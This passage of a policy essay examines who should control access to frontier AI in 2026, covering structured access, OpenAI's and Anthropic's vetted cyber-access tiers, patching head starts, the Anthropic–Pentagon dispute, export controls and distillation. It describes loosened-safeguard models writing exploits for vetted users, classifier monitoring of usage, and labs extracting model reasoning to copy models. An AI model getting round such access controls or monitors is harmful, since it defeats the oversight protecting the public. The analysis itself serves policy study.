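Shevlane thinks that releasing a model in stages by size is a crude way to control its use. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, not just at propaganda, and OpenAI could not monitor what people did with their copies or take them back. Shevlane sees this as a general problem with sharing dual-use information, because any amount that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into the problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it fully.

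Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them the information needed to copy or alter it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may use it and for what. For example, a company that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. The developer also has to stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards, or from building their own copy. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved customers use through its servers.

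The arrangement still depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 ended with the weights on the internet, where the company no longer controlled them. With the structured access used in 2026, a developer can admit more and more users without releasing the weights, so it can still turn any of them away.

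### How trusted access works

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 to give security workers fuller use of its models. In mid-April it began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI presented this shift as a matter of principle in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Anthropic named its launch partners for Project Glasswing, saying it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

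OpenAI still has to approve applicants. Individuals need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key to sign in. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on his blog in April that an outside firm, Persona, processed photos of users' government IDs, and that the best tools required a separate application. Organisations describe their security work and what they want the model for. OpenAI reviews each request and warns that buying its products does not guarantee approval. In April the company promised "clear, objective criteria". By November the factors it considered included the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves a lot to judgement.

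Approved users mainly get a model that refuses less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the difference with a published flaw in web software. When a user asked for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave only to more strictly vetted users, built a tool for attacking live websites. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

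Automated classifiers then monitor how people use the models. An early version, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills, and sometimes flagged harmless work by mistake. Monitoring only works where the company can see what users are doing, so OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers who don't let it retain their data or who use its models through another company's platform.

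Revoking access is the simplest part. OpenAI's terms for participating organisations require them to report suspected misuse immediately, and let the company suspend or end their access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. This lets OpenAI quickly cut off a criminal, but also a customer who has done nothing wrong. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for the programme under its current name, OpenAI concedes that its identity and use checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

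By late November, Daybreak had two tiers. Blue, which individuals can apply for, loosened the safeguards on models such as GPT-6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 models required Red, which is for approved organisations, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber required a further approval. Anthropic had moved towards a similar design in October, when it opened a three-tier programme to security professionals and said it would transfer Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

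OpenAI also applied this approach to biology. On 16 April it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research, for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting. In September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

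The argument that restricted access gives defenders time applies poorly to biology. A software maker can often fix a flaw in weeks, while OpenAI says a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to approval. A few months' lead would do little to prepare treatments for a new pathogen. The case for restricting GPT-Rosalind therefore rests mostly on keeping dangerous users out.

### What a head start is worth

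Restricting a new model to defenders can give them a head start on patching software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model can find 10,000 serious flaws, that defenders patch 400 a week, and that they have the model for 12 weeks before attackers get anything comparable. Defenders will have patched 4,800 flaws by then, leaving 5,200 unpatched.

More generally, if there are N flaws and defenders patch r a week during a lead of L weeks, N − rL flaws remain unpatched when the lead ends, or zero if that is negative. The table holds N at 10,000 and varies r and L.

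| Flaws patched per week | Left after a 4-week lead | Left after a 12-week lead | Left after a 24-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,600 | 8,800 | 7,600 |
| 400 | 8,400 | 5,200 | 400 |
| 800 | 6,800 | 400 | 0 |

Patching twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lead. If defenders patch only 100 flaws a week, even a lead of almost six months leaves most of the flaws unpatched.

The number of flaws left on the day the ability spreads understates the benefit, though. If defenders keep patching 400 a week, they need another 13 weeks to clear the remaining 5,200. An average of 2,600 flaws are open during that time, for a total exposure of 33,800 flaw-weeks. With no head start, all 10,000 flaws are open at the beginning and take 25 weeks to clear. An average of 5,000 are open during that time, for a total of 125,000 flaw-weeks. A lead long enough to patch 48% of the flaws therefore cuts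 total exposure by 73%.

The calculation assumes that attackers have no useful tools during the lead and that nobody writes new flaws, and both assumptions overstate the benefit of restriction. It also treats all flaws as equally serious, so defenders who patched the worst ones first would gain more than it estimates.

Patching has been far slower than 400 a week, at least where outsiders can count it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May, and 97 of them were confirmed patched, or about 15 a week since Project Glasswing began. *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's figures, reports that serious bugs took about two weeks on average to patch and that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck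 counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, or 0.8% of the findings. Partners may also have fixed many flaws in their private code, which these counts would miss.

If these rates are typical, the people who repair software are the bottleneck, and a longer lead helps little unless they can work faster. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but the split still looks odd if maintainers are the bottleneck.

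### A sentence from Anthropic

In announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic described what might happen if such abilities spread: "The fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe."

The sentence names the economy, the public and the state as things to protect, though these tend to be associated with different gatekeepers. A reader who cares about only one of them still has a reason to accept the remedy. In Van Leeuwen's terms, the sentence is a rationalization because it justifies restriction by what restriction would prevent. The word "fallout" also suggests a comparison with nuclear weapons.

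The sentence has several elements of a securitizing move. Anthropic has expert standing and describes a threat to things people want to protect. In the next sentence it offers a remedy, Project Glasswing, which it calls an "urgent attempt" to use the abilities for defence. But the remedy is an ordinary commercial measure, and "could be severe" is the language of risk.

It is also very hard to refute, because a year without disasters would be consistent with it. The preceding sentence is easier to check because it contains a forecast that the abilities will soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Anthropic evidently considers itself one of the committed actors, but many of its critics disagree.

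### The developer as judge

The obvious objection to the safety case is that the company that builds a model also decides how dangerous it is, chooses which customers may use it, and charges them. Outsiders can't easily check the company's assessment of the danger. In a post on a well-known security blog, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic published its count of vulnerabilities but not the details, and "just says 'trust us'". Independent testers may not solve this problem if they depend on the developer for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raised the worry that auditors would lose early access if they shared unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets it.

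The choice of customers raises a separate fairness problem. When GPT-Rosalind was open only to American businesses, Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) asked who defines a "legitimate" user and how researchers outside Western institutions would get equal treatment. Since OpenAI expanded access in September, researchers abroad can apply through their organisations, but OpenAI still decides which organisations are eligible.

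Shevlane anticipated this objection and partly accepted it. Structured access does give the developer power over others, so Shevlane proposes subjecting that power to outside rules, which governments or independent bodies could set. Shevlane argues that releasing the weights would not distribute the same power, because each user could use the model freely but nobody would have a say in how others use it. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't help users much while the outside rules don't exist.

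The companies reply that somebody had to decide and no public body was ready to. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described the policy apparatus as "slow and rickety" and worried that early government actions were at least a year out of step with AI's progress. The timing supports this, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview eight weeks before Executive Order 14409. OpenAI can also point out that in 2019 it suggested that governments monitor the capabilities of AI systems more systematically.

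The reply is right about who could choose the users in April 2026, but less right about who could judge the danger, because British and American government institutes could already test models. A company could have let one of these institutes publish its own assessment and still chosen the customers itself. The fact that public bodies were not ready in April also doesn't show that a company should still be choosing in December. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for its cybersecurity work "in the medium term", though it did not offer to hand over the choice of users.

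### What a lasting restriction would need

The safety argument supports restricting a model only while its premises hold, and some of them can change. Safeguards can improve, and defenders either finish their repairs or run out of time when attackers catch up. In the invented example, the head start ends after 12 weeks whether or not the defenders have finished, and the company would then need another reason to keep restricting the model. OpenAI describes its own programme as temporary. It expects access to broaden as verification and monitoring improve, and in early 2026 its goal was for very few users to need to join the programme.

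An argument for a lasting restriction needs further premises. One could be that each new model finds flaws the previous one missed, so defenders need a new head start every time. Each model would then be restricted only temporarily, but the newest models would always be restricted. Daybreak's tiers already look a bit like this, with looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users while the newest models require Red. The premise is plausible, but it is a prediction about software security that the original argument doesn't contain.

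It is also possible that no safeguard will ever be good enough for some abilities. Biology is probably the best candidate, since nobody can patch the human body. But keeping such an ability from dangerous users permanently would also require stopping every other developer from releasing a model that has it. Amodei wrote in November that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. A company can restrict only its own models.

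## The security case: governments should decide who gets access

A government can bind every developer on its territory, which no company can do. Supporters of government control over access to frontier AI also argue that the strongest models are becoming instruments of state power. In their view, a company that chooses who may use such a model is making national security decisions it was not elected to make.

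### Spies, wars and elections

The best-known statement of this case is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) by about 2030 and thinks a lead of months could decide a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such a lead could be decisive because a state with superintelligence could use it to speed up all its later military research.

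Part of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. A model like Mythos Preview is already useful to anyone who wants to break into foreign networks, and governments don't normally let manufacturers decide which foreigners may buy such tools.

The companies also seem unable to protect their models from spies. RAND, a US research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights, and only the top levels are meant to withstand states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached even the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies compare their security with that of ordinary tech start-ups. Proper protection would mean vetting and monitoring researchers, moving their work into rooms built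 for secret material and guarding the data centres, and only a state can provide much of this. Weak security is also a serious problem for the safety case, because a company's care in choosing its customers no longer matters if China steals the model's weights.

Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon there is, governments should command it. Private firms make parts for American nuclear weapons, he notes, but may never possess a finished one. Leaving such a weapon to a chief executive would, in his view, be like giving Elon Musk the nuclear arsenal. He does not expect governments to be especially competent, but he trusts courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these have lasted for centuries. The AI companies' special governance arrangements, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference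 to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes the democratic point most sharply in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it has embedded its technology in military systems. Voters can remove a president who misuses military AI, but they can't remove a chief executive. This is probably the best of the arguments, but it only supports control by governments that stay answerable to courts and voters, and it means little to people who can't vote in the country concerned.

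### What the proposals would centralise

Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across intellectual work in general. The essay calls this "The Project". The government might work with the AI companies much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and would not have to nationalise them, but the companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would fund trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, since even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. The government would keep control of military uses, while companies would develop civilian ones once the initial danger had passed.

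Aschenbrenner presents the Project mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that most of the political predictions have not come true. The labs have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated trillions. Some of the deadlines are still a year or more away.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a rather different plan with three parts, of which deterrence is the most original. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a state close to building a superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first, by corrupting a training run or, in the extreme case, bombing a data centre.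 Since every state knows this, none dares to openly seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

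The second part, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips and prevent the theft of model weights, and companies would have incentives to detect and block malicious users. The third part, competitiveness, includes making chips at home, adopting AI weapons and setting legal limits on what AI agents may do.

The two plans conflict. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, rivals would sabotage a national project that hurries towards superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner's would. Their prediction isn't obviously right. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it eventually let China build the bomb.

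In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a single national project, like the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether this would be wise but proposes measures to make it less dangerous. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over major decisions, such as whether to train a new model. Staff would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever training had scaled up by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Anyone could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative. Either the technical staff or the leadership could stop work in an emergency, and the project could pass certain checkpoints only with positive evidence of safety.

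Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes specialised auditors, a division to follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises (including an attempt by insiders to seize power), research into how to verify international agreements, and limits on how much of the research AI systems could take over. Above all, the leadership would have to stay willing to give up the race if it could not make AGI safe. These conditions are demanding, and a government in a hurry might well drop the ones that slow it down.

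Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied governments and companies. The partnership would move the largest training runs to heavily guarded facilities, starting with a pilot project and eventually absorbing the remaining private projects. An international agency would check that each country regulated its developers properly, and countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that such a partnership could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by big technology companies or by one state. But Belfield concedes that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms meant that frontier training no longer needed enormous, visible data centres.

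| Proposal | What it would centralise | Who would control access | Main check on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Researchers, computing power and training of the strongest models | The US government, with close allies | Existing constitutional checks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tracking of chips and protection of weights, but not development | States, with companies screening users | Rivals' threats of sabotage |
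| Hastings-Woodhouse | All US development of AGI | The US government | An expert board with binding authority |
| Belfield | Frontier training runs | The US and allied governments, with companies | Several member states and outside inspection |

Protecting secrets may not require centralising development. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that security agencies already know how to guard the secret information they would give a model, so they can protect that information and leave general-purpose models to the market. This argument addresses the risk of leaked military plans better than the risk of stolen model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a government project would be secure. It says the leading labs have probably been penetrated already. It also warns that a project built with today's components could bring Chinese sabotage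 devices into its data centres, and replacing the suppliers would take years.

### From safety institutes to security institutes

When Belfield wrote in September 2024, governments were forming an international network of AI Safety Institutes, public bodies that would test models for dangerous capabilities, effects on society and loss of control. In February 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to RUSI, the US body's mandate shifted towards national security, and independent evaluators have also begun working more closely with security agencies.

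Renaming an institute doesn't necessarily change its work. The American centre's tests of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 are the sort of thing a safety institute would have done. The new name may matter more for what the public gets to read. People expect a safety inspector to publish its findings, but a security agency has a standing reason to classify them, just as the government classified the threshold in Executive Order 14409.

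### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to use security powers against Anthropic, which would not accept its contract terms. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed its usage rules for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts should permit "any lawful use", and that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, which Anthropic refused to do.

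President Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. They told every federal agency to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that they banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

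The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She called the government's evidence "slim". Lin acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on national security, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). But the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* quotes her as writing that an empty invocation of national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate ...". SiliconANGLE reports that shortly before the ban, officials had indicated that they might declare Anthropic essential to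 national security. MeriTalk notes that the ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it declined to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch, but the court replied that the company shapes Claude's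 behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The court also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

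On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

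So far, the security powers have worked mostly within the Pentagon's own supply chain. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but it lost the wider ban, and Anthropic went to court instead of dropping its two prohibitions. The Pentagon has a good argument for buying from companies that accept its terms, but a much weaker one for damaging the rest of a company's business. Other companies could be affected more than Anthropic, since they now know what may happen if they refuse. Congress could reduce that risk. In July, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that the next defence bill contained language against designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

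### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but it objects to a few people deciding, on terms that outsiders can't see, who may use the models. It expects this to have three consequences.

Access becomes fragmented because each developer and government sets its own tiers. Even the European Union's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate access" that developers should give independent evaluators. A defender of government control could reply that one national authority would replace these tiers with a single set of rules. That's a fair reply if the authority publishes the rules, which the White House declined to do with its framework.

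The second consequence is the exclusion of every country except the United States. The June directive showed that foreign users could lose a model overnight. On the security side, Aschenbrenner proposes bringing close allies into the Project, on the model of the wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their nuclear research. He would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves. Belfield would make the allies partners from the beginning. The US government's actions in 2026 did not look much like either plan.

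RUSI considers capture the most serious risk. It means that the government pressures companies into doing what it wants, which is close to the opposite of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone, and a company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request. A company may also comply because being a trusted partner is good for business. Thayer would presumably see nothing wrong with elected officials having the upper hand over military suppliers, but that defence doesn't cover pressure over which hospitals or foreign companies can use a commercial model.

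### When a shared danger becomes a national one

Another objection is that treating a shared danger as a national security problem can make countries less likely to cooperate on it. In a 2023 study, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined why great powers often fail to deal with dangers to everyone, using cases that include the control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In each case, some people saw a threat to humanity that called for mutual restraint, while others saw mainly a threat to their own nation that called for strength. Sears calls appeals to protect humanity "macrosecuritization" because they ask people to protect something larger than a state. These appeals tended to fail when the great powers adopted the national view. After the Second World War, for example, proposals to put atomic energy under international control gave way to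 an arms race because each side thought falling behind was the greater danger. Cooperation went better on the ozone hole and, to some extent, on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation.

*Situational Awareness* fits the national pattern closely. It uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times, and Aschenbrenner worries most about an adversary stealing the weights of a model that could automate AI research. If Sears is right, describing AI this way makes cooperation less likely. The forecast of a race may even help cause one, because Chinese officials can read it too. If it does, calling the main claim descriptive, as Aschenbrenner does, is a weak defence.

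Sears's evidence has limits. There are few cases, and Sears studied only three in detail. Sears also counts not reducing the danger as failure, so part of the link between national framing and failure is true by definition. Rivalry between great powers might cause both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would achieve little.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the same assumption that justifies racing to build superintelligence also makes the race more dangerous. Racing makes sense for a state only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But rivals who believed this would have a strong reason to attack before the leader finished. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and whoever did control it might escape democratic checks at home.

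Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Credible inspections could then be enough to stop the race. This depends on whether leaders prefer mutual restraint to winning, which nobody can know for certain about Washington or Beijing.

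The security side can accept much of this. States signed the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, when they saw almost everything in terms of national security. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is also mutual restraint, though it relies on fear rather than the trust that Katzke and Futerman rely on. Aschenbrenner adds that solving safety problems may require slowing down, which competing companies will find hard to arrange among themselves. A government project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety.

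But it might not want to. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, and continued after learning that Germany was not close to having one.

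## The competitiveness case: a national lead must be protected

Supporters of the competitiveness case care more about the United States having frontier AI before China than about who controls it domestically. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview, Amodei argued that whoever establishes dominance in AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere".

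Anthropic makes the fullest company version of this case in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. It argues that the countries that build the strongest AI will shape the rules for its use and can put it to military use within weeks. Strong models also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI produces leads in those fields too. Anthropic thinks a lead held by a dictatorship would be worse than one held by a democracy, because dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could replace them. It concludes that democracies should deny Chinese labs advanced chips and models, adopt AI quickly themselves and sell it to the rest of the world.

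Anthropic's strongest example of why a national lead matters is its own model, Mythos Preview. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built a similar model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws by itself. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticises most of Anthropic's paper but grants that this claim has "some validity". A Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities might oblige a lab to share such an ability with the state, though the regulation's wording is unclear.

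### The entente strategy

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", a name taken from a forthcoming RAND paper, for getting and using such a lead. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He called the plan his current guess, and would have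 settled for a temporary advantage.

Anthropic's 2026 version is more confrontational. In 2024 the coalition was to win countries over by offering them the benefits of AI. By 2026 Anthropic also saw exporting American AI as a way to deny Chinese companies "global footholds", and it wanted to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company still favours safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In a January 2026 essay, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei also argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

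In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, regardless of one's ethics or geopolitical views. Nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so in Tegmark's view the winner of the race would lose control of it. The plan also requires China to wait while the coalition isolates it. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) warns that if Chinese leaders believed the American companies' predictions, they might attack Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

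### Keeping chips from China

Chips are probably the easiest ingredient of AI to withhold. Ideas spread through papers and departing employees, but only a few companies, in the United States and friendly countries, make the best chips and the machines needed to produce them. In the CFR interview, Amodei disagreed with people who saw the cheap and capable model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 as proof that export controls had failed. He estimated that the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, yet companies have raised their spending about tenfold a year because, at any given time, more chips still produce a better model.

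These figures also suggest that controls can only delay China from reaching today's US capabilities. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much AI computing power as China. If methods improved fourfold a year in both countries and China's stock of chips stayed the same, China would need log 11 / log 4, or about 1.7 years, to match what the United States can do today. If its stock also grew tenfold a year, it would need log 11 / log 40, or about eight months. The calculation is crude, because it assumes that both sides have equally good methods and that nothing else matters. But it fits Anthropic's hope for a lead of one or two years, and it shows why the company worries so much about loopholes that let China's stock grow.

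The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports in 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS would now judge each sale individually instead of presuming it would refuse. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that the United States had enough of the chips and that a US third party had tested them. BIS (2026) then tightened its position in guidance dated 31 May, which told exporters that sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China needed licences, wherever those companies were located.

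Export law still covered selling chips but not renting time on them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on export-controlled chips in South-East Asian data centres. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

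"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H200 chips would reach that threshold. Operators can't stay below it by spreading the work across linked sites, and the rule still applies if an operator changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

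Chinese companies seem worried. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says the new rules and American companies' measures against distillation have delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Both reports appeared a week after the rule took effect, so they are better evidence of what the companies fear than of what the rule has done.

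Ding's main objection to the controls is that they may speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which later controls could not reach. Amodei conceded in 2025 that they might, so the two disagree mainly about when AI's effects will arrive. Amodei thought Chinese chips were about four years behind and expected China to catch up over ten or twenty years, but he thought the next ten years would decide who dominated AI. Ding thinks AI may take at least ten years to affect national power, in which case China could have its own chips by the time they matter most.

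### Stopping Chinese labs from copying models

A Chinese lab can also catch up by distillation. It opens many accounts with an American developer, often fraudulently, sends the developer's model huge numbers of prompts, and trains its own model on the answers. The answers are especially useful if they reveal the reasoning behind them, because the lab's model can then learn how to work through a problem. In September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

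Much of the response to distillation has come from the developers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, since doing so could help them extract the model's reasoning, and isolated its models more strictly from one another. The government has been more cautious. Officials nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi Jinping. Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

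Ding doubts that Anthropic, which settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, is the right company to complain about copying. That is a fair point, but it doesn't affect whether the copying happened. Ding also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's concern that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt American AI developers. This seems the better objection, since American developers also train models on the outputs of other models. Measures against copying also affect honest customers, because a developer can't always tell them apart from a lab harvesting answers.

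### Using openness to compete

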